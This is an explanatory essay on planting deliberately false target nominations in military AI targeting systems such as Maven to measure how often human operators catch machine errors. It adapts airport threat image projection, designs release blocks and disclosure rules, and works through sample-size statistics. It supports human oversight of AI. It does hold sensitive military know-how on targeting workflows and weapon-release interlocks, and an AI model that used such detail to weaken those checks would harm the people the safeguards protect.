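# Planting false target nominations to measure how often operators catch machine errors

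## The measurement problem and the airport practice that suggests an answer

Some targeting systems use software to search sensor data for possible targets and leave a human operator to approve or reject each one. Each proposal that a particular object, person or place is a valid target is called a nomination. The operator is there to catch the machine's mistakes, but it is hard to find out how many they catch, because in ordinary use nobody reliably learns which nominations were wrong. One way to measure this is to insert deliberately false nominations and count how many the operator rejects. Airports have used a similar method for more than two decades, inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

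### How a nomination reaches an operator

A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US Defense Department. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the sequence. Image-recognition models scan live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. An analyst checks the machine's label. A user can then select the detection, compare the weapons in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen.

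Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's target-management software, describes a board with columns for the stages of an attack, from identification through approval and execution to damage assessment. Operators move each target from column to column and can attach photographs and documents to it. The board can draw on a list of places that forces must not strike. An administrator can set which approvals the software requires for sensitive targets. Moving a nomination forward may take little physical effort. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, an opinion piece, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer demonstrating it to an audience with a few mouse clicks.

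According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before Maven. The US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). A month earlier, critics had warned at a hearing in Washington that AI targeting might move faster than people could check it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

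An operator's "yes" means different things at different stages of targeting. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College design study by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, places human checks at two points. An analyst may re-inspect a fresh detection before it moves on. Later, an officer in the fires cell, the team that directs artillery and other strikes, validates the target and authorises the attack. Re-inspection creates a queue because satellite data could yield thousands of detections in a short time. The study therefore proposes a controller that lets a detection skip the queue when the software's confidence is high and the commander has accepted more risk. A human always makes the final decision, but at the fastest setting nobody has to look at the nomination before then.

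That last check matters legally because the law of war's principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A classifier's confidence score bears on only part of that duty, since it estimates the probability that an image contains, say, a military truck. A correctly identified truck may still be carrying flour to a village. The estimate can also be wrong. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of software trained on summer pictures of exposed targets and then used on half-hidden ones in winter. If the operator approves the nomination without scrutiny, there may be no later check on whether the attack is lawful.

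Software can also miss a real target, which leaves the operator no nomination to judge. Lowrance and colleagues point out that only analysts who spot-check the raw imagery, without any cue from the machine, can find those omissions. Planting false nominations doesn't help find them, because it tests only whether operators catch things the machine wrongly proposes.

### What ordinary use leaves unknown

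Every reviewed nomination falls into one of four cells.

| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Nomination is correct** | Correct approval | False rejection |
| **Nomination is false** | Approved error | Catch |

The catch rate is the share of false nominations that the operator rejects, calculated as catches divided by the sum of catches and approved errors. The false rejection rate is the share of correct nominations that the operator rejects, calculated as false rejections divided by the sum of false rejections and correct approvals. Neither rate means much alone, because an operator who rejects every nomination has a catch rate of 100 per cent but makes the system useless.

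A commander who looks at the system's log sees only how many nominations the operator approved and rejected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes 1,000 nominations, 50 of them false, and that the operator approves 865 and rejects 135. The operator may have caught 40 of the false nominations and wrongly rejected 95 good ones, for a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false rejection rate of 10 per cent. Or the operator may have caught only 10 and wrongly rejected 125, for a catch rate of 20 per cent and a false rejection rate of about 13 per cent. The log is identical in both cases, but 10 mistaken attacks go ahead in the first and 40 in the second.

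Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each nominated object was, and in war that is seldom known. After a rejection, nobody strikes the object, and usually nobody has a reason to identify it later. After an approval, damage assessment can show that a vehicle burned without showing whose it was. An approved mistake that analysts logged as a destroyed launcher is counted as a success. Reporters do write about civilian deaths from strikes, as Shabibi did in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), but outside inquiries have to start from a death or an error that somebody noticed. A tally of confirmed errors is therefore only a minimum for the number of approved errors, and the tally alone can't show how far above that minimum the real number is.

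A planted nomination, or plant, avoids the difficulty because its makers know it is false before the operator sees it. If an operator rejects 40 of 50 plants, the catch rate on plants is 80 per cent, and no one has to inspect a bomb site to calculate it. How well this rate predicts the operator's catch rate on the machine's real errors depends on how closely the plants resemble those errors. Plants also fill in only the lower row of the table, so they don't measure how often operators reject genuine targets. An operator suspicious enough to reject half of all genuine targets would score very well on plants.

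An examination away from the job also has known answers, and it would be far simpler to run. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), saw merit in such tests for airport staff because everyone gets the same images and no supervisor helps. But they also noted that targets appear far more often in a test than at work, which can change how readily people call something a threat. People presumably also try harder when they know they are being tested than they do late in a shift.

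No published account of planted nominations in a fielded weapon system has been found. CSIS and Palantir describe validation, approvals and activity logs without mentioning planted tests. Armed forces have reasons to keep such tests secret, so the lack of published accounts is only weak evidence that nobody runs them. Public evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, and airports have the longest record of planting known items in live work.

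### Threat image projection

The airport practice, threat image projection (TIP), began in the United States. The Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990 directed the FAA to improve the human side of airport security, and a government task force concluded that human performance was the critical element in screening. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, Fobes and McAnulty (1995) planned a trial at Los Angeles International Airport with 24 screeners working with projected threats in one terminal and 30 working without them in another. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, the FAA had started a national rollout by June 2000 and planned to have 1,200 systems at 454 airports by the end of 2002. An FAA adviser said in the article that the idea was about ten years old but could not be used until personal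 computers were fast enough to run it.

Airports turned to software partly because covert tests, in which a person tries to carry a real prohibited item past the checkpoint, become less reliable when the same person repeats them. *Threat image projection system*, a US patent filed in 1998, notes that screeners come to recognise the tester and pay more attention when that person appears. Using many testers costs more.

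TIP uses a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. The 1995 plan called for at least 300 images of separate items and 300 of complete bags with a threat inside, with each object shown from at least two angles. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of the practice. They studied four years of records from a European airport and found that TIP scores predicted results in covert tests. The libraries there held about 1,000 images each and showed every item from four angles. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

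During ordinary screening, the software picks a bag and an item and merges the two images, so that a fictional gun appears among a passenger's real clothes. It can also show an entirely fictional bag between two real ones. In the patent, the frequency of insertions depends on the number of bags and a random element, so screeners cannot predict the next one. The software also checks whether the item fits in the bag. If it does not, as when a large weapon would extend past the edges of a small purse, the machine cancels the projection and informs the screener. Buser and colleagues put the usual rate at 1 to 4 per cent of bags. At their airport it was 2.9 per cent, or roughly one bag in 35.

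A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fictional. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, list a message for each of three outcomes: the screener found the projected item, missed it by letting the time limit pass, or raised an alarm when the machine had projected nothing. The patent gives six seconds as an example of the time limit. On the American machines of 2000, a miss also stopped the conveyor belt and displayed an instruction to search the bag.

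When a screener correctly reports a fictional item, the item disappears and the screener has to examine the image again, since a projected gun may have covered a real knife. If the screener presses the button when the machine has projected nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.

The software stores each response under the screener's login. The main score is the hit rate, the share of projected threats that the screener reports. European Union rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold. Under the patent's design, the X-ray machine stops scanning bags if nobody has downloaded the data for 90 days. In Britain, the contractor QinetiQ describes in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* how it reviews image libraries and prepares a monthly analysis for the regulators. The practice is still growing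 there. The government's register of approved libraries, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025), began covering hold baggage in April 2026.

TIP's first American planners meant it to improve screeners' performance as well as measure it. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and Fobes and McAnulty expected regular fictional threats to keep screeners alert. If that works, the planted items change the performance they are meant to measure. TIP is also much better at recording misses than false alarms. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate because the system gave only a total for rejected bags without a projected threat, and many of those bags contained nothing more serious than a large bottle of liquid.

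### From finding a threat to refusing a false one

Applying the method to weapons reverses the task. At the airport, the software plants a fictional threat, and the screener succeeds by finding it. In a targeting system, the operator reviews targets the system has already nominated. The plant is a nomination with no valid target behind it, and the operator succeeds by refusing it. A screener who is quick to see bombs will therefore do well on TIP, while an operator equally quick to see enemies will do badly on planted nominations. The side effect on alertness presumably reverses too. Frequent fictional threats make a screener readier to raise an alarm, and frequent false nominations could make an operator readier to refuse, even when the nomination is correct.

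Cormier and Fobes's airport plan comes close to the military arrangement. Their scanner, the CTX 5000, automatically searches many more checked bags for explosives than staff could open, and raises an alarm over anything suspicious. An operator studies the outlined region, with figures for its density and mass, and marks the bag CLEARED or SUSPECT. Cormier and Fobes wanted to insert fictional bags with alarms attached, some true and some false, in a proportion that a supervisor could adjust. An operator who clears a planted false alarm, like a targeting operator who rejects a planted nomination, has caught an apparent machine error. To check realism, investigators would look for a visible flaw in the plants if operators marked planted false alarms SUSPECT more often than the scanner's own false alarms. The document is a plan for trials at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, and contains no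 results.

Even this precedent differs from targeting in the consequences of a wrong answer. A baggage operator who confirms a false alarm causes an unnecessary search, so the procedure is to mark a bag SUSPECT whenever the operator cannot establish that it is safe. Under the principle of distinction, a targeting operator in doubt should instead lean towards refusal. Opening the bag also shows whether the alarm was false, while a targeting operator who rejects a genuine nomination usually has no comparable way to discover the mistake.

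The most serious difference is what happens after a miss. A projected gun isn't real, so if a screener overlooks one, the worst result is a stopped belt and a mark on the screener's record. But a targeting operator who misses a planted nomination has approved an attack. Unless a technical barrier, called a release block, keeps that approval from reaching weapons, commanders and other units, it will have the same effect as any other approval and endanger whatever is actually at the planted location.

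## How a planted nomination would pass through a targeting system

No military example has been published, so this section describes a possible design that draws on existing work. NATO and NASA publish safety rules for dangerous software, and the US Navy has studied what might happen when simulated aircraft appear on the displays of real aircraft. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in AI advice across many kinds of work, an exercise called a reliance drill. The way these sources are combined here is inferred, as are the four kinds of plant, the position of the release block and every detail of the example.

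In this example, targeting software nominates a civilian lorry carrying long steel pipes as a missile launcher. From above, both look like long vehicles with tubes on the back.

### Four ways to turn a lorry into a launcher

The easiest plant to justify is a replay of a mistake the software has made. Suppose it nominated a lorry as a target some months ago, and footage from the same afternoon showed workers unloading pipes from it at a farm. The test team, the few people who make and schedule plants, keeps the image and its data and later returns them to the queue. A replay matches the machine's own errors more closely than any invented case could, and its unedited image has no editing flaws. Operators may still recognise the plant if they remember the case or notice summer foliage in January. Replays also cover only mistakes that somebody discovered, and a retrained model may no longer make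 them. If a replay escapes the test and leads to a strike, the weapon will hit the farm and anyone there at the time.

A false label needs no archive, because the test team alters a live detection. The software correctly identifies a real lorry, and the team changes the label to "launcher". This imitates a plain classification error. Nothing in the picture looks wrong, but the plant may be too easy to spot, since real errors presumably occur mostly on vehicles that resemble launchers. Classifiers of the type Lowrance and colleagues describe score every possible class, so the team could pick lorries for which "launcher" came a close second. The team would still have to know that the lorry was harmless, which is hard to establish in a war zone. If a false label escapes the test, it carries the current position of a real vehicle with a driver in it. That makes false labels the most dangerous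 plants, so they don't belong in a live queue.

A plant can also show a genuine launcher. Suppose one parked beside a warehouse on Monday and left that night, and the lorry parked in the same spot on Wednesday. The plant pairs Monday's picture with Wednesday's date. The nomination is false because the launcher has gone. Errors like this should be common in a large war. Lowrance and colleagues note that planners prepare many targets 24 to 96 hours ahead and mobile vehicles will probably have moved by then.

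The operator cannot detect the plant from the picture of the launcher, only from records that contradict it, so the plant measures whether the operator opens those records. CSIS reports that one American command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The operator must have access to at least one record that contradicts the plant. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, and nobody could detect a false date that every available record supports. If the plant escaped the test, the weapon could hit the lorry, and the altered record may also spoil the tracking of the real launcher.

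In a synthetic scene, the team draws everything, including the lorry, its pipes and the road. The scene can imitate mistakes that nobody has recorded yet, and the team knows the nomination is false because the lorry never existed. It is probably also the easiest kind of plant to recognise. Drawing can leave artefacts, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, and even if the picture is flawless, no other sensor will have recorded the lorry arriving. Forging traces in the other feeds would make the plant more convincing but much harder to remove. A plant that escapes could still cause harm, because its coordinates refer to a real place. The team could choose coordinates in open sea, but an operator would immediately recognise a launcher nominated there as a plant.

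A working programme would probably mix replays, outdated records and synthetic scenes. *Threat image projection system*, the airport patent, lets a manager set the share of each threat category, for example 30 per cent bombs and 20 per cent guns. Hunter and colleagues would also vary how obvious the mistakes are, because missing an obvious one is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one.

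### From the simulator to the whole chain of command

A planted nomination can be harmless or lethal, depending on where the operator encounters it. The safest place is a simulator with no connection to real weapons, and Hunter and colleagues would allow military drills only there. Their example is an operator who watches for hostile activity, and the argument for caution is stronger when the operator approves strikes. They suggest long sessions to reproduce the sustained attention that a real watch demands, but everyone in a simulator still knows that nobody will die.

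Sessions that use recorded feeds at an operational console are closer to the job, because operators use their own equipment and see real imagery at its real pace, though they still know the session is an exercise. The one advantage of recordings over live work is that the test team can spend weeks finding out what each object was, including those the software nominated correctly.

The main danger comes at the changeover, when somebody may mistake a live console for a replay or the reverse. NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) covers overriding interlocks, which are devices that prevent dangerous actions. If staff must override an interlock for training or tests, the design must ensure that they cannot accidentally leave it overridden when the system returns to operations. A computer must not control the override. A key switch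 or an unplugged cable would do. The guidance also includes a check that the supplier has ruled out "silent mode changes", in which a system enters a different safety state without the operator noticing.

Planting false nominations in the live queue is the closest match to the airport practice. It tests operators while they believe that their next approval may kill somebody, which neither a simulator nor a recording can do. But each plant takes attention away from a real nomination, and an operator who has seen plants before may mistake a real launcher for a plant.

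*Exercise Management Considerations for Live, Virtual, and Constructive (LVC) Training* (Kaste, Neville and colleagues, 2015) reports similar worries from ten people in naval air combat, most of them F/A-18 aircrew. They were worried about exercises that mix real and simulated aircraft, probably without marking which is which. A fighter's radar might lock on to a simulated aircraft instead of the real one flying beside it, leaving the pilot to search for something that isn't there. Crews might also assume that a "shot down" aircraft was simulated, and then meet it flying out through the exercise area. These are practitioners' predictions, not recorded accidents, but the second matters most for targeting because the crew would be mistaking something real for part of the test.

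In the most realistic arrangement, a planted nomination that the operator approves goes on to the authorising officer and the commander, and is blocked only at the weapon. This would show how many of the operator's misses the later checks catch. If an operator catches 80 per cent of planted nominations and the officer catches half of the rest, together they catch 90 per cent. But a commander may also divert a drone or hold back a convoy in response to a planted target, and a block at the weapon prevents neither.

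Exercises are a better place to test the whole chain. *LVC-Enabled Range Technology* (Littler, McLean and Smith, 2019) describes an exercise in which live jets, people in simulators and computer-generated forces fought a mock battle while an audience followed it from a mission room. Everyone involved knew it was an exercise.

Recorded feeds therefore seem to provide most of the information with much less risk. A commander would need to plant nominations in the live queue only to learn whether operators behave differently when the consequences are real.

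### One plant, from selection to decision

Suppose a commander wants to know how often operators catch the software's mistakes, and the test team replays video of a lorry carrying pipes that the software wrongly nominated. The team first checks that a careful operator could catch the mistake. The video shows a civilian cab and, for two seconds, the open ends of the pipes. The team keeps the software's original confidence score, say 87 per cent, because under the controller that Lowrance and colleagues propose, the score helps decide whether an analyst sees the nomination at all. If the commander accepts more risk overnight, the controller might send the same lorry to an analyst on Monday but straight to the authorising officer on Tuesday.

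A second person, who hasn't seen the team's reasoning, checks the original footage and confirms that the vehicle was a lorry. But a live nomination describes the farm as it is now. If a real launcher has parked there since the footage was taken, the planted nomination is correct, and an operator who rejects it makes a mistake. The checker therefore looks at the farm again shortly before insertion and cancels the plant if there is any doubt.

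Software then picks the moment at random. As in the airport patent, the number of plants rises and falls with the workload, so a quiet hour has few. Hunter and colleagues give the example of one planted mistake in every thousand emails. At that rate, an operator who reviews 200 nominations a shift would see a plant about once every five shifts. At the 2.9 per cent that Buser and colleagues found at their airport, the same operator would see nearly six a shift.

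The lorry could by chance appear on screen during an attack on friendly troops. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could secretly time drills to avoid emergencies, or that some users could suspend them. Both precautions make sense, but they distort the result by leaving out the moments when haste probably causes the most errors.

The planted nomination enters the queue at the same point and in the same format as real detections, with an identifier that is hidden from the operator. Software then checks it for contradictions, much as an airport baggage scanner checks whether the image of a planted gun fits inside the bag. For example, it might check whether the drone that supposedly took the picture is in the air. If the drone isn't, the software cancels the plant and tells the operator, who may already have seen part of it.

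Before approving or rejecting the lorry, many operators would ask a drone crew for another look or call a colleague. The test team needs a rule for this in advance. It seems fairest to count a request for more evidence as a separate result, and to have the software reveal that the nomination was planted before the drone changes course. Phone calls are harder to handle because they don't go through the software.

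### The release block

If the operator approves the lorry, the release block has to act at once. The defence publication Janes reports, from conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, that once a person approves a target, the software behind Maven can complete the link from sensor to weapon itself. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds that by 2023 Maven could pass fire missions in real operations to AFATDS, the US Army's artillery control system. The block therefore belongs directly behind the approval button, before the decision reaches another screen. If the only block were at the gun, everyone between the operator and the gun would still believe the target was a launcher.

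One barrier isn't enough. NASA's software safety rules forbid designs in which a single software event or action can start an identified hazard. Similarly, NATO requires that if a weapon needs two signals, such as one to arm and one to release, they must not both come from the same register, a small store inside the computer. A planting system could apply this principle by adding a second block at the artillery system, which would refuse any mission aimed at a location on its own list of plants.

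The two blocks must rely on different information. If both check for the hidden identifier and somebody forgot to attach it, both fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force plants 2,000 false nominations a year and operators approve a fifth of them, leaving 400 for the blocks to stop. A single block that fails once in a thousand times would let one through about every two and a half years. Adding a second block with the same failure rate would lengthen that to about 2,500 years if the two failed independently, but would make no difference if they always failed together.

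To contain plants, a broken block should fail shut. It should pass a nomination only with positive proof that the nomination is live, and treat any nomination with a missing or garbled marker as a plant. NATO's guidance takes a similar approach to the codes for "safe" and "armed". The codes must differ enough that an error in up to three bits cannot turn one into the other, and software that reads anything else must return to a safe state.

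But a block that fails shut will sometimes hold back a genuine nomination, and a real launcher may fire in the meantime. NATO also requires that a system cannot inadvertently identify operational hardware as simulated. To fail shut and still meet this requirement, a block needs an alarm and a way for an officer to release genuine nominations it has held, but that override could also let a planted one through.

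If both blocks fail, the system processes the lorry as an ordinary fire mission. AFATDS can check the mission against the limits that planners have set to protect friendly forces, civilian sites and airspace, but it cannot tell whether the lorry is carrying pipes or missiles. The authorising officer might notice the error, but sees the nomination only after an operator has approved it. Someone on the test team should therefore watch every plant until it has been removed from the system, and should have the power to stop everything. NATO requires that an operator can cancel processing with a single action, and aircrew in exercises can end the whole event by calling "knock it off", but neither measure can stop a shell that has already been fired.

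NATO's guidance provides a more basic objection to planting in a live queue. It allows operational software only the features that the system requires, and it recommends ways of leaving out test code altogether so that it can't run by accident. Live planting puts test code inside operational software. A key switch can separate a training session from a real one, but software has to separate planted nominations from real ones in the same queue. The guidance's list of past accidents begins with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in patients' deaths, whose designers had replaced most of the hardware interlocks of earlier models with software. Careful engineering might answer the objection, but using recorded feeds instead of a live queue avoids it.

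### Disclosure, removal and logging

Once the block has stopped the approval, a message tells the operator that the lorry was a plant. Airports disclose plants immediately, and the reason to do so is stronger in a targeting system, where an operator who thinks the launcher is real may warn a patrol about it. The message should also appear after a correct rejection, or the operator may report a software fault that never occurred. It should appear before the lorry vanishes from the screen, because Kaste and colleagues warn that unannounced changes to a display can distract crews at a critical moment.

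Removing the planted nomination is hard because modern targeting systems are designed to copy information widely. A naval officer in NTSA's *Navy's Push for Blended Training Picks Up Steam* says that in exercises, the picture operators see feeds other shared information systems. In a system built like Maven, or like the one Lowrance and colleagues propose, copies of the lorry nomination could end up in several places.

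| Where a copy may be | How it gets there | What removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' maps | Maven users share a live, synchronised view (CSIS) | Delete it everywhere and tell whoever saw it |
| Another fires cell | A busy cell may pass targets to a quieter one (Lowrance and colleagues) | Bar plants from transfer, or recall them |
| Allied networks | Maven can send approved products to partners automatically (CSIS) | Bar plants from release in advance |
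| Written summaries | Language models search thousands of detections for patterns (CSIS) | Produce the summary again without the plant |
| The classifier's training data | Staff add false detections as negative examples (Lowrance and colleagues) | Exclude every plant |

Keeping the lorry off colleagues' maps would prevent the most immediate of these problems, but a colleague who looks at the same farm and sees an empty yard will give the test away. A reasonable compromise is to show the planted nomination only to one team whose members all know about the programme.

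Littler and colleagues had a related problem with aircraft. Sensors sometimes split one track into two, making it unclear which one carries the simulated data. The researchers therefore require a reference that lasts as long as the object does. The lorry's identifier should likewise stay attached to every copy, so that the test team can search for it afterwards. If the team cannot account for all the copies, planting stops until it can.

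The log belongs in a separate store, outside the daily count of reviewed targets. It records the kind of plant, the supporting data that the operator opened, the decision and the time it took, whether the block worked and when each copy disappeared. Few people should have access to it. Under the airport patent, only a federal security manager, the highest of four user levels, can schedule projections, and ordinary screeners cannot open the performance reports. Investigators of a later, real strike would also need the log to check whether a plant was on the operator's screen at the time.

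### What operators know

A force could tell its operators that plants exist but not when they will appear, or it could tell them nothing. Telling them nothing seems better for measurement, because people who expect tests may be more careful than usual. But the first disclosure message would end the secret, so a force that wants to keep it must never tell operators that a nomination was planted. An operator who approved the lorry would then go on believing that a strike had followed, and might tell others. Operators who later found out would have reason to doubt real nominations. If a plant escaped the test, nobody in the room would know to call a halt.

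For a live queue, it is better to tell operators that tests will occur but not when. Hunter and colleagues have the same approach in mind when they describe drills without warning of the exact moment. The danger is that an operator under pressure may think a nomination is probably a test and approve it carelessly or dismiss a real launcher. The standing instruction therefore has to be to treat every nomination as real until the screen identifies it as a test.

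In air exercises, a controller can tell crews how many of the aircraft ahead of them are simulated. Telling operators how many nominations in a targeting queue are planted would ruin the measurement, so a button that suspends the test is a better safeguard. After an operator presses it and the software confirms that no plants remain, everything on the screen is real. The log should record each use, because an operator who suspends the test whenever work gets difficult will have a catch rate measured only during easy hours.

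### Testing correct nominations as well

If every planted nomination disclosed to operators is false, they will learn that rejection is always the safe answer. Hunter and colleagues recognise this risk and would use the debriefing after each drill to keep people from becoming too sceptical. They note that an organisation could in principle also test for unjustified distrust. In a targeting system, that means measuring the false rejection rate, which requires nominations known to be correct.

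Testers can seed the queue with replays of confirmed launchers and count how many the operator rejects. These replays need the same release block as the lorry. The launcher was real when the drone filmed it, but it has probably moved, and an approval that got past the block would send a weapon to its old position. Seeded launchers also make the test harder to cheat on, because an operator who suspects a plant still has to work out whether the vehicle is a launcher.

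The alternative is an audit, in which independent analysts with more time and later footage re-examine a random sample of decisions, which must include approvals as well as rejections. In the first case of the invented log described earlier, an audit of the 135 rejections alone would show that 95 of them, or 70 per cent, were mistaken. But the operator also approved 855 correct nominations, so the false rejection rate was only 10 per cent.

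An audit gives the operator no extra items to review and needs no release block. But auditors who rely on the same imagery may repeat the operator's mistakes, and they will be unable to identify some objects no matter how long they look. The correct answers for seeded launchers are more certain, but they cover only the kinds of launcher that someone has been able to confirm.

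## What the counts can and cannot show: sample size, precision and bias

Operators who reject 40 of 50 planted nominations one month might reject 36 or 44 the next without having become any better or worse at catching errors. This chance variation in the catch rate shrinks as plants accumulate, at a rate given by standard formulas. But if the plants are easier to spot than the machine's real errors, the measured catch rate will be too high however many the team inserts.

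### How many plants a catch rate needs

The simplest model treats each plant as a toss of the same weighted coin. If operators have a true catch rate of p on plants and judge n of them independently, the number of catches follows a binomial distribution, the usual model for counting successes in repeated yes-or-no trials. The observed rate then scatters around p with a typical error, called the standard error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). The textbook 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side:

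observed rate ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The observed rate is used in place of p, the true rate, which is unknown. If a force repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of its 95 per cent intervals should contain the true rate. If a team catches 40 of 50 plants, the interval runs from 69 to 91 per cent, so the team could be missing between one plant in eleven and nearly one in three.

To plan a programme, the team fixes the margin of error it will accept, E, and solves for n:

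n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Estimating a catch rate near 0.80 to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 plants. If plants make up 3 per cent of the queue, operators must review about 8,200 nominations to see that many. One operator who reviews 200 nominations a shift would need 41 shifts. Airports can reach that number more easily, since the screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied each saw an average of 345 planted threats per half-year.

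The formula squares the margin, so halving it takes four times as many plants. A team with no idea what rate to expect should plan for 0.50, where the variance is greatest, as Stevenson (2021) advises in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*. That raises the number of plants needed from 246 to 385. Stevenson also warns against confusing absolute and relative margins. "Within 5 per cent" of 0.80 could mean 5 points or 5 per cent of 0.80, which is 4 points. By coincidence, the second reading also requires 385 plants.

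The textbook interval is good enough for planning but a poor way to report results. If operators catch 20 plants out of 20, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about their true catch rate. Less obvious failures occur in the middle of the range. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 20 per cent (or 80, since the formula is symmetrical), the interval contains it 94.6 per cent of the time with 30 trials but only 92.8 per cent with 98. Extra data can make the interval less reliable because catches come in whole numbers, so the possible intervals move in jumps. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness when they simulated test scores for language models. With 100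 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true score 92.5 per cent of the time.

Both groups recommend the Wilson interval, which keeps every candidate rate that the data do not contradict and judges each candidate by its own standard error. For x catches in n plants, with c for x/n, it is:

(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96√n/(n + 3.84) × √(c(1 − c) + 0.96/n)

Forty catches in 50 then give an interval of 67 to 89 per cent, and 20 in 20 give 84 to 100 per cent. For more than 40 trials, Brown and colleagues suggest a shortcut that can be done by hand, which is to add two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses and then use the textbook formula. Forty catches in 50 become 42 in 54, and the interval is again 67 to 89 per cent.

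### Rare misses and falling performance

A commander may need to know only that misses are rare, not the exact catch rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) treats the equivalent medical problem, a small drug trial in which no patient suffers harm. If operators miss a share q of plants, the probability that they catch all n plants is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives 59 plants for a miss rate of 5 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent. So if operators catch 59 plants in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of plants.

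Even an operator who misses 2 per cent of plants, well inside the 5 per cent limit, has only a 30 per cent chance of passing this test by catching 59 in a row. If one miss is allowed, the test needs 93 plants, and the same operator's chance of passing rises to 44 per cent. The team has to decide how many misses to allow before the test starts, because the 95 per cent confidence no longer holds if it extends the test after each miss until the operator passes.

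Commanders may also want to know whether performance has dropped, for instance after a software update. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives an approximate formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it detects a real drop of the stated size four times in five. For a drop from 0.90 to 0.80, n is about 199 plants in each period. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* applies the formula to repeat surgery after ankle fractures and finds that distinguishing a 5 per cent rate from a 10 per cent rate takes 433 patients in each group. Detecting a rise in an operator's miss rate from 5 to 10 per cent would take about as many plants in each period.

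| What the force wants to show | Plants | Nominations reviewed if 3% are plants |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate near 0.80, within 10 points | 62 | about 2,100 |
| Catch rate near 0.80, within 5 points | 246 | 8,200 |
| Catch rate near 0.80, within 2.5 points | 984 | 32,800 |
| Miss rate below 5%, with no misses | 59 | about 2,000 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with no misses | 299 | about 10,000 |
| Fall from 0.90 to 0.80 | 199 in each period | about 6,600 in each period |
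| Fall from 0.90 to 0.85 | 686 in each period | about 22,900 in each period |

A large force can reach these numbers, but a single operator cannot reach most of them in the few months before the software, the enemy or the operator's job changes.

### Why twenty plants from one operator count for less

The coin model assumes that every operator has the same catch rate. In practice, some operators catch more errors than others, so two answers from one person resemble each other more than two answers from different people. If the team happens to test a weak operator 20 times, those 20 results together lower the average.

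Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a factor by which they multiply the sample size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of plants per operator and r, the intracluster correlation, is the share of all variation that comes from differences between operators. With 20 plants each and r = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. This raises the number of plants needed from 246 to about 713, spread over 36 operators. At a 3 per cent planting rate, the force has to review nearly 24,000 nominations. If the average catch rate is 0.80, r = 0.1 means that operators' true rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

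Giving each operator more plants helps little. However many plants one operator judges, the results provide no more information about the wider force than 1/r independent plants would, which is ten here. With 100 plants each, the programme would still need 27 operators and about 2,680 plants. It would need at least 25 operators however many plants each one judged.

Uneven workloads increase the number of planted nominations needed. In Stevenson's version of the formula, the factor grows with the variation in cluster size. If operators average 20 planted nominations each but the standard deviation is 10, because some work busier shifts, the factor rises from 2.9 to 3.4 and the total needed rises to about 836.

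It is uncertain whether a correlation of 0.1 is realistic. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's length to its reliability, to the airport records of Buser and colleagues gives only 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, the 246 plants would become about 340. But the airport screeners had all passed the same certification and most did well, which leaves little room for differences between them. A targeting force with less uniform training should probably plan for a correlation above 0.02 until it has its own data.

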